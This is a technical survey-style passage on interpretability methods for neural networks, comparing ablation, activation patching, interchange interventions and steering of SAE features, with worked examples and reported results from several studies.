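Khemais gives an example with $n$ carriers, for any $n \geq 2$. Every carrier has weight 1, and its value is 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B. Adding a constant makes the score on B equal −1. With three carriers the constant is 0.5, so the score on A is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The table shows what happens on input B.

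| Intervention | Carrier values | Score | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Patch one carrier from A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.5 | A |
| Ablate one carrier | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Ablate all three | 0, 0, 0 | +0.5 | A |

Patching any one carrier flips the decision, but ablating any one does not. A researcher who only patched would call each carrier decisive, while one who only ablated single carriers would call each dispensable. These results are the same for any number of carriers, because patching one always adds 1.5 to the score and ablating one always adds 0.5.

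The disagreement again comes partly from the choice of replacement value. In this model, replacing a carrier's value with any $v$ changes the score by $\beta_i(v - \alpha_i(B))$. Patching uses $v = 1$ and ablation uses $v = 0$. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zero lies at $\lambda = 1/3$, so ablation moves the value less than halfway to the opposite input's value.

Khemais also found the disagreement in a small trained transformer. The network had to look up a key's value, and in one format the prompt showed the key in disguise. Patching one component between formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that feed the same component left 57% of the disguised prompts correct. In nearly all the errors, the network treated the disguised key as the real one, so the ablation had removed the decoding step and left the lookup intact. The component clearly matters to decoding,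 even though the network still answered most of the disguised prompts correctly after the ablation.

### When the damage is general

A large effect can mislead too, because some parts of a network are fragile and almost any disturbance there does harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in an image classifier that combines two kinds of processing block, Mamba and attention. They replaced a block's output with its mean and recorded the drop in accuracy on 50,000 images. As a control, they took the change this replacement makes to the activations, shuffled it across channels (the entries of the activation vector), and applied the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed.

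In the smallest model, the attention block L2B4 looked the most important because removing it lowered performance by 1.13 percentage points. But the shuffled changes lowered it by 1.29 points on average, and a second control, which kept the size of each channel's change but flipped some of the signs, lowered it by 1.35. So the drop gives no reason to think that this block's computation matters more than the others'. It may only show that the network is sensitive to changes at that point.

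The same test did find differences in DeiT-Small, a classifier with only attention blocks, where real ablations lowered performance by up to 4.2 points more than their controls. It also showed that a control can be too harsh. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4. Kousar and Zia added the sign-flip control because shuffling can move large values into channels whose values are normally small. They also averaged over ten shuffles, since a single shuffle can give a misleading result. For one block of another classifier, the gap between the real ablation and the shuffled control fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten.

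A block may still matter in combination with others even if ablating it alone does no more harm than the control. Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision model lowered performance by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. Shuffled changes to all six, aligned with one another as the real ones are, lowered it by only 7.8 points. The content of these blocks therefore matters a great deal, which ablating them one at a time does not show.

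Controls for SAE features should also match the tested features in how much their ablation removes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) pairs each feature with another that is active on the same prompt and whose decoder column has nearly the same length. Removing the tested features changed the model's next-word probabilities far more than removing the controls. However, each feature was tested at the prompt and position where it was most active, while its control only had to be active. Ablation removes the activation times the decoder column, so it probably removed more for the tested features, which may explain some of the difference in effect.

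### The Freeway agents

In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. An agent that always presses UP earns about 65% of the best possible reward without looking at the traffic. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents for this game and others while leaving their image-processing layers at random initial weights. The first trained layer had 64 neurons, but only a handful had an average activation above 0.01. Norton set these active neurons to zero and let the agents continue playing.

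| Freeway agent | Active neurons | Normal reward | Reward after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 22.2 | 21.5 |

The five agents have similar rewards and similar numbers of active neurons, and only the ablation distinguishes them. The remaining neurons in the layer are nearly inactive, so removing the active ones cuts off almost all information from the screen. Agents 3, 4 and 5 evidently don't need that information. A sixth agent had no active neurons and still earned a reward of 21.1.

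Norton concludes that the neurons of agents 1 and 2 are a genuine information bottleneck. However, neither agent scored better than one that always presses UP, so their neurons may have supplied little more than a constant push towards that action, which zero ablation also removes. Agent 1 earned 22.4 when Norton silenced the active outputs of the *next* layer instead, which is direct evidence that it does not need vision. Mean ablation would help to distinguish the two explanations, since it removes information about the current frame but keeps any constant push. The evidence for a bottleneck is stronger for another agent, whose image-processing layers Norton did train. It earned 30–31, more than always pressing UP can explain, and its reward fell to zero without its active neurons.

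One of Norton's Pong agents had only three active neurons. One of these neurons hardly distinguished between moving up, moving down and staying, yet removing it cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4. Norton attributes the drop to the neuron's role in estimating how well the game is going. But that estimate only guides training, so the neuron must also affect the part of the network that chooses actions during play.

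### Features that match but never activate

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy network whose true features he knew in advance. It compressed 32 features into eight numbers, and after training it represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on those eight numbers and matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature whose direction was most similar. By the usual standard, an SAE has recovered a true feature if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. (Bal ignored the sign, so exactly opposite directions also counted as a perfect match.)

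To ablate a match, he presented inputs that contained only the one true feature, set the matching SAE feature to zero, and computed

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the output for the true feature}}{\text{average absolute change in all other outputs}}$$

A value near 1 means that the ablation did as much damage elsewhere as to its target. In a good SAE, the median was 169, but ablating two of the 22 matched features had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE, ablating 17 had no effect. These features were never active when the true feature was present, so there was nothing to remove.

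Bal's abstract describes the 17 of 22, or 77%, as features that pass the 0.90 standard. This overstates the result, because the poor SAE had recovered only about a tenth of the true features by that standard, and most of the 17 were bad matches. A second run, after retraining, gives a fairer result. The good SAE recovered all 22 true features, and two of its matches were never active. The poor SAE recovered 18, and three of its matches were never active.

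The failures in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. They occurred because the toy network had saved space by placing some pairs of true features in exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each pair. That feature's activation cannot be negative, so it responded to one member of the pair and never to the other. For one pair, the SAE feature was active on every input with the first true feature, with a specificity of 535, and on none with the second. Further training would not help, because the SAE's features already lay almost exactly along the lines these pairs shared.

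Checking whether a feature is ever active on the relevant inputs takes one pass through the SAE and would have caught all of these cases before any ablation. It also prevents the wrong conclusion that the network does not represent the feature. The toy network represented the second feature of each pair, and the ablation failed only because the SAE feature did not track it.

Bal ran a similar audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. The model's true features are unknown, so he estimated a direction for each concept from the prompts and lowered the standard to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of their matches was never active. The median specificity was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so ablating a typical match affected its own concept's words only slightly more than those of the other concepts.

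## Activation patching as a test of what a feature carries

Ablation can show that behaviour depends on a feature, but not what information the feature passes on. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry many facts about the prompt, including that it is in English, that it gives a location, and that its subject is the Colosseum. Removing a feature that carries any of these facts could spoil the answer. Activation patching lets the experimenter choose which fact to vary, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to ablation in most situations. Replacing an activation with one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, and using one from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum does the reverse. If inserting the Louvre activation moves the answer from Rome towards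 Paris, that part of the network carries information about the landmark.

### The interchange intervention

A precise label should predict the new answer, not just that the answer will change. In their audit of GPT-4's neuron labels, Huang and colleagues tested such predictions with *interchange interventions*, the formal name for activation patching. Suppose neuron $a$ has the label "years", and the model completes "The year after Y is" correctly for every year in the test. The experimenter picks two versions of the prompt, a *base* input $b$ with the year 2023 and a *source* input $s$ with the year 2000:

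1. Run the model on the source and store the neuron's value, $z$.
2. Run the model on the base, but set the neuron to $z$ and let the later layers work with that value.
3. Compare the completion with the one the label predicts, 2001.

The label passes on this pair of inputs if

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $M(s)$ is the whole model's state on the source, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is its state on the base with the neuron held at $z$, and $\tau$ picks out the completion. If the model still writes 2024, it did not take the year from this neuron. If it writes 2010, the neuron affects the answer but does not carry the year in the way the label describes.

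*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs that pass. For a set $P$ of base–source pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The result needs a baseline. If a task has two possible answers and half of the pairs share the same one, a patch that does nothing scores 50%.

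The source's answer is the right prediction only because the year is the sole difference between the two prompts. Geiger and colleagues define IIA more generally. The hypothesis is a small algorithm, and a patch passes if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. In their example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the task is to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning both contain equal shapes or both contain unequal ones. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results.

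| Run | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Pairs alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: △△, △□ | Yes | No | No |
| Source: □△, △△ | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the first comparison from the source | No | No | **Yes** |

The answer is "no" for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. A group of neurons that carried only the final answer would fail this test. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network in which four neurons hold each comparison. When they patched those neurons, the network's output matched the algorithm's for every combination of inputs.

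In these examples, patching tests a more specific claim than ablation. Ablation usually tests only whether the answer gets worse, while patching tests whether it changes to exactly 2001, which a model disrupted by a meaningless value is unlikely to write. The patched value is also one that the neuron takes on some input, unlike many of the constants used in ablation. It can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the network, which is processing 2023, and a patch sometimes succeeds through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

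### How prompts, measures and direction shape the result

A patch can only detect what differs between the two prompts. The most studied example is *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task that Li and Janson gave GPT-2 small, here with the prompt "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and the answer "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names, each of which traces something different:

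| Names in the changed prompt | Answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The recipient's name and its place in the list |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The recipient's name but not its place |
| John and Mary … Alice | Unclear | No name occurs twice |

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such choices matter by patching *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Earlier work had identified three "Name Mover" heads that copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching found at most one of the three. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, nearly every version of the method found all three.

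Some researchers add random noise to the network's representation of words instead of swapping the words. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts like the one about the Colosseum, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the network off-distribution. On normal IOI sentences, the Name Movers give 58% of their attention to the recipient's name. Under noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other, so the noise disturbed these heads as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend swapping words where possible.

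The choice of output measure can also hide a component. Two heads in the IOI task lower the probability of the right answer. In the changed prompt, the original answer has a probability of only 0.03 on average, so patching in one of these heads can lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it.

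The *logit difference*, which is the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, has no such floor and revealed both heads. But it can make a patch that simply breaks the network look like a partial success, because the network strongly favours the wrong name on the changed prompt and breaking it lowers that name's score. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately.

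Patches can also go in either direction. Inserting a value from the original prompt into a run on the changed one shows whether it *restores* the answer, and is a test of sufficiency. Inserting a value from the changed prompt into a run on the original shows whether it *breaks* the answer, and is a test of necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda give a simple case in which these tests disagree, where a component C combines signals from A and B:

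| How C works | Restoring A or B alone | Breaking A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both signals | No effect | Answer lost |
| C needs either signal | Answer restored | No effect |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the disagreement. Let $Y(p,q)$ be the logit difference when the network reads prompt $p$ and one component has its value from prompt $q$, with 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the changed one. Then

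$$\text{restoring} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) \qquad\qquad \text{breaking} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

$$\text{breaking} - \text{restoring} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

They call the gap in the last line the *interaction*, which measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is processing. For one Name Mover in GPT-2 small, restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase among all 144 heads, but breaking it lowered the difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop.

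The interaction shrinks as the two prompts become more alike. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by restoring and by breaking gave almost identical results, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With three new names in the IOI task, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. However, very similar prompts can hide relevant heads. Some heads that help detect a repeated name nearly disappear from the results when both prompts contain one.

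### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's neuron labels

In 2023, Bills and colleagues published neuron labels written by GPT-4, the largest automated attempt at the time to explain a language model's parts. Huang and colleagues audited the labels within months. Researchers still labelled single neurons then, before SAEs became the usual tool, so the numbers below apply to those labels and not to current ones.

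Bills and colleagues had scored each label by asking GPT-4 to simulate the neuron's activations and correlating the simulation with the real values. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random and first tested them as activation claims, with two sets of sentences per label:

- *Inputs that fit the label.* GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label describes and wrote a sentence around each. The neuron should be active on all of them.
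- *Inputs that activate the neuron.* Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for these, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the label. All of them should.

A manual check found that more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

| Measure | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron | 0.64 |
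| Recall | Share of the inputs activating the neuron that fit the label | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.56 |

Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. But even these top-scoring labels were wrong for a third of the inputs they described and left out half the inputs that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and was inactive on days that did not follow "on". Another, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, was just as active on "drastic" and "major".

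Within the sample, a label's original score was no guide to its F1 (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Suppose GPT-4 labels a neuron "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron is active only on "2000". Half of the label is wrong. The original score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random. The top five contain "2000", so the mistake will normally show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

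$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the test includes one is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, this label could get a perfect score. The score therefore had the same weakness as top-activating examples, because labels were hardly ever tested on rare inputs that the label covers but the neuron ignores.

For the effect claims, Huang and colleagues grouped neurons whose labels named the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. These concepts covered about 80,000 of the 300,000 labels. Each concept had two tasks, which GPT-2 XL could already solve. In one, the model converts miles to kilometres. In others, it puts a verb into the past tense or names the capital of a country. For every task, they made 256 random base–source pairs and patched the top $K$% of neurons in a layer, with $K$ from 1 to 100. They ranked the neurons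 in three ways:

- by GPT-4's score for a label that named the concept;
- at random;
- by how closely a neuron's activation followed the concept's words in the test inputs.

On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out had about the same interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as randomly chosen ones, so the labels would have been little help to someone trying to edit, for example, how the model handles capitals. For numbers, the labeled neurons did better than random but still far worse than neurons ranked by their activations.

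### Labels, neurons or tasks

The labels are at least partly responsible. Patching neurons ranked by activation transferred the concept much better, so the layers did contain suitable neurons that the labels failed to identify. The activation ranking had an advantage, though, because Huang and colleagues computed it on the test inputs. Many labels were also too vague to test. More than 30% contained "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only things that go on a pizza.

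A single neuron was too small a unit, so better labels would not have solved everything. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching one neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept, which is still a large group. In the activation tests, information was spread so widely that it hardly mattered which neurons a probe read. A probe on 16 neurons with similar labels could tell whether a text fitted the label with an F1 of 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69.

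Patching also works on directions, which avoids this problem. Geiger and colleagues describe a version that rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these between inputs, and rotates back. For a single direction $d$ of length 1, this changes the base activations $x_b$ to

$$x_b + \big((x_s - x_b) \cdot d\big)\,d$$

where $x_s$ are the source activations. Only the component along $d$ comes from the source. For an SAE feature, the natural equivalent is to add $f_i(x_s) - f_i(x_b)$ times the feature's decoder column. In a network trained on the task with pairs of shapes, the individual weights give no hint of the algorithm, but Geiger and colleagues report that a suitable rotation can be learned under which the swaps match it.

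The choice of tasks is harder to judge. Patching every neuron in a layer had strong effects, most of all in the first layer, so a successful transfer could show up in these tasks. But two tasks cannot cover everything a model does with numbers. A neuron in an early layer may detect that a number is present, and one in a middle layer may compare two numbers, yet both could have the label "numerical values". The label describes only what activates a neuron, so it offers little help in choosing a task. A description of the neuron's effects on the output would help more. Huang and colleagues treat success on one task as strong evidence for a label, and each failure as a reason to trust it less.

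### What patching one site at a time cannot see

Patching usually replaces the value at one place in the network, or *site*, and recomputes the values that depend on it. Suppose that patching a head this way changes the logit difference by 0.5. Explanations of larger circuits often reuse such a number, assuming that the head would have the same effect if an earlier head changed too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that single-site patching generally cannot test this assumption.

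Take two sites, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. Summarise each output by one number, $a$ and $b$, with the values $a_0$ and $b_0$ when nothing is patched. Suppose that B normally responds to A along a straight line, $b = ma + c$. There are two ways to patch a single site:

- *Patch A.* B recomputes its output from the new value, so the network always ends up on the line $b = ma + c$.
- *Patch B.* A comes earlier and does not react, so the network always ends up on the line $a = a_0$.

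Now consider the term

$$g(a,b) = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The second factor is zero whenever the experimenter patches A, and the first factor is zero whenever the experimenter patches B. Adding any multiple of $g$ to the output formula therefore changes none of the results, no matter how many values the experimenter tries.

In an invented example, let $a_0 = 1$ and $b = 2a + 1$, so $b_0 = 3$. Mechanism 1 outputs $a + b$, and mechanism 2 outputs $a + b + g$.

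| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch A | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch B | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch A, hold B at its normal value | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Patch both | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Single-site patching can show only the first three rows, where the mechanisms agree. Patching B alone adds 3 to the output under both. In the last two rows, where A has changed, the same patch to B still adds 3 under mechanism 1 (from 5 to 8) but adds 6 under mechanism 2 (from 3 to 9).

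The problem grows with the number of sites. If the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in the values of $k$ sites, it has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients. Patching one site at a time reveals the output only along $k$ straight lines, one for each site. Four values determine the polynomial on each line. All the lines pass through the unpatched state, so they share one value, and the experiment can fix at most $1 + 3k$ of the coefficients.

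| Sites | Coefficients | Numbers fixed | Share left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These percentages depend on strong assumptions: one number describes each site, every connection is exactly linear, and the output is at most cubic. They are shares of the dimensions of a set of possible formulas, not the probability that a given explanation is wrong. Less can go undetected with other kinds of connection. Kadu and colleagues prove that if B responds to A through a normalisation step, which transformers use to rescale activations, only polynomials of degree 5 or more can go completely undetected. If B responds through a softmax, the function that attention heads use to divide their attention, no polynomial can go completely undetected.

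Real networks therefore need not have exact blind spots, and Kadu and colleagues found none in 185 runs with GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each run used a pair of attention layers, one number for each layer's output, and the same cubic formulas. But patching a single site often gave only weak evidence about the term $g$. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of $g$ was more than ten times as large when both sites were patched as when only one was. In 180 runs, this ratio exceeded that of 95% of randomly chosen terms.

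Kadu and colleagues planned this analysis after they had inspected the data, and many runs shared prompts and tasks. The result also concerns only how visible such an interaction *would* be. To find out whether one exists, an experimenter has to run the missing combinations and compute

$$T = Y(a,b) - Y(a,b_0) - Y(a_0,b) + Y(a_0,b_0)$$

where $Y$ is now the output for given values at the two sites. $T$ is the change in B's effect when A changes. In the invented example, it is 8 − 5 − 7 + 4 = 0 for mechanism 1 and 9 − 3 − 7 + 4 = 3 for mechanism 2.

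For this joint test, Kadu and colleagues returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. B was a Name Mover, and A was one of the earlier heads that steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. They tried 256 combinations of values in each of 31 runs. In the median run, changing A altered the Name Mover's effect by a root mean square of 2.62% of its typical size. So the single-site measurement was a good approximation on average, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%.

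They then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. In all eight templates, the change was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds, because in the first set of runs the full range was usually more than six times the typical effect. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish clearly from rounding errors.

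A cubic fitted to the single-site results could not replace the joint test. When Kadu and colleagues used one to predict $T$, the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

The test also sets the Name Mover's output to a chosen value, so it shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively, but not how the earlier head changes the Name Mover's output.

The 2.62% is compatible with the large interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for a Name Mover in the same model, where restoring had almost nine times the effect of breaking. Their figure covers everything else that differs between two prompts, while Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head at a time. Interactions between large groups of heads can also be substantial. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit with values from prompts that contained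 three new names, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added up, patching all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but the actual drop was 3.68. The 118 heads help the model while the circuit works normally, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is patched.

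## Steering as a test of what a feature causes

In steering, the experimenter pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction, at a chosen strength, while keeping the input the same, and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. For example, if a feature promotes the concept "hair", steering with it should make a model that is continuing "She saw a" write about hair. Steering doesn't need a suitable source prompt, whereas activation patching does, because patching can only insert values that a feature takes on some other input.

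### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simpler form of steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $d$ to the activations $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d$$

The other form *clamps* a feature, which means holding it at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input. For SAE feature $i$, with activation $f_i(x)$ and decoder column $d_i$, this gives

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp features this way. With $c = 0$, the formula is the ablation that subtracts a feature's contribution from the original activations and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

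The two forms lead to different predictions, as with the Pong feature from the ablation example. That feature gives the height at which the ball will arrive, and its values on four frames are 3, 4, 4 and 9.

| Intervention | Feature values | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 4, 9 | The paddle meets the ball |
| Add 2 | 5, 6, 6, 11 | The paddle follows the ball, two units too high |
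| Clamp at 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | The paddle goes to height 9 every time |

Adding to an activation shifts it but keeps its information about the current frame. Clamping sets the activation to a constant, which erases that information as ablation does, but the constant is one that should produce a particular behaviour.

### Finding a useful strength

Steering a feature weakly often changes nothing visible, because the word that was already most likely remains so. Steering it very strongly overwhelms everything else in the activations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows both problems on the prompt "She saw a", using one feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B that is active on the word "primary" and another that promotes the word "hair".

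| Strength | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A woman in the distance, dressed in black | The same sentence |
| Intermediate | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess |
| High | "School" over and over, with an occasional "primary" | "Hair" over and over |

Someone who tried only the low strength would conclude that neither feature has any effect. At the high strength, it is hard to tell a specific effect from general damage.

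No single steering strength suits every feature, so Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each feature. They used some of the steered responses to choose the strength and others to measure the result, because the best of many strengths will look good partly by luck.

Choosing the best strength helps to show what a feature can do, but it makes comparisons between features unfair, because one may simply get a harder push. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, equalise the effect instead. They adjust each feature's clamp until the model's predictions for the next word have shifted by a fixed amount, measured by the *KL divergence*:

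$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $q(w)$ is the normal probability that the next word is $w$, and $p(w)$ is its probability under steering. Their targets were 0.25 and 0.5, averaged over several open-ended prompts. To get a sense of scale, suppose that words about war normally have a combined probability of 10%. If steering raises it to 50% and leaves the proportions within each group of words unchanged, the divergence is

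$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$$

A rise to 36% gives a divergence of about 0.25. With a target divergence of 1, a feature about buying things made the model write little except "purchase". Matching the divergence makes a control feature disturb the predictions as much as the tested feature does, so only the content of the change differs. But the match covers only the first word after the prompt, and the texts can drift apart by different amounts after that.

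### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this method to ask whether feature labels describe effects as well as inputs. They gave every label two tests.

In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. If the feature stays inactive on all ten sentences, the label fails, so scores can fall far below 50%.

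In the output test, the experimenters clamp the feature at four strengths while the model continues each of three prompts, such as "I think", which gives twelve short texts. They then clamp two random features, using the same targets for the divergence, to make a set of twelve texts for each. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the label and all three sets and picks the set that fits the label. Guessing would score 33.3%.

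The labels came from three methods, with GPT-4o mini writing the final description in most cases:

- *Top examples.* The explainer reads the texts that activate the feature most.
- *Vocabulary projection.* The experimenters multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The explainer reads the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This takes one matrix multiplication, but it ignores all the layers between the feature and the output.
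- *Token change.* The experimenters clamp the feature on 32 random snippets of text and average the change in each word's score. The explainer reads the 20 words at either end of the list.

The table gives the share of labels that passed the output test. "Residual" features come from the main stream of activations that runs through a transformer, and "MLP" features from the layers that process each position separately. The margins of error are 2–3 points.

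| SAE features | Top examples | Vocabulary projection | Token change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that labels based on outputs do better on this test across models and feature types. This conclusion fits the Gemma features well, but the differences in the other rows are small and sometimes reversed.

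All the scores are low. If we assume that the judge either recognises the right set or guesses, a score of 49.2% means that it recognised the right set for about 24% of the Gemma features, and 56.5% means about 35%. Wrong labels could explain the low scores, but so could the negative clamps. Half of the clamps were negative, and SAE features never take negative values by themselves. In a published example with a feature for epidemics and invasions, all six texts with positive clamps mention an epidemic, an emergency or a crisis, and none of the six with negative clamps does. The judge may therefore often have had useful evidence in only half of the texts in a set.

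Labels from top examples did much better than output-based labels on the input test. For the last three groups in the table, 40–56% of them passed, compared with 6–25% of the output-based ones. Giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence often improved results on both tests. For the residual features of GPT-2 small, 60.4% of the combined labels passed the input test and 47.2% passed the output test, compared with 44.4% and 44.1% of the labels from top examples alone.

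One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. A label based only on the top examples or only on the effects of amplification would mention business or war, but not both. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in competitive settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

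Such cases are fairly common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the two kinds of label for 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and described complementary aspects for 23%. For another 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the other, and for the remaining 13% there was no clear relation.

Output-based labels can also suggest inputs that might activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had been inactive on every text in a large dataset, and built prompts from the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. 62% of the residual features and 9% of the MLP features became active on at least one prompt, and in most of these cases a single word was enough. These features were not necessarily useless, because they had been inactive only for lack of the right input in the dataset.

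### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues suggest that many features have one main role, either detecting something in the input or promoting something in the output. They use the 20 words that score highest in each feature's vocabulary projection to give the feature two scores.

The *input score* uses up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active. It is the share of these sentences whose most activating word is on the list of 20.

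The *output score* measures whether steering makes the listed words more likely. The experimenters amplify the feature strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed word that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that word has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ words, they compute

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without steering. For a word near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is close to the word's probability.

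The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while the "hair" feature has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Most of the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues sampled from two Gemma models likewise scored near zero on at least one measure, and only a few scored high on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, which may mean that they do intermediate work that neither score captures.

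The few features with two high scores have odd effects when amplified. One is active on the word "contact", but amplifying it makes the model write "lenses". Amplifying the "primary" feature produces "school". In both cases, the model continues as if it had just read "contact" or "primary". Both features affect the output in a way that fits their activation labels, but they would fail a test that only counts how often "contact" or "primary" appears.

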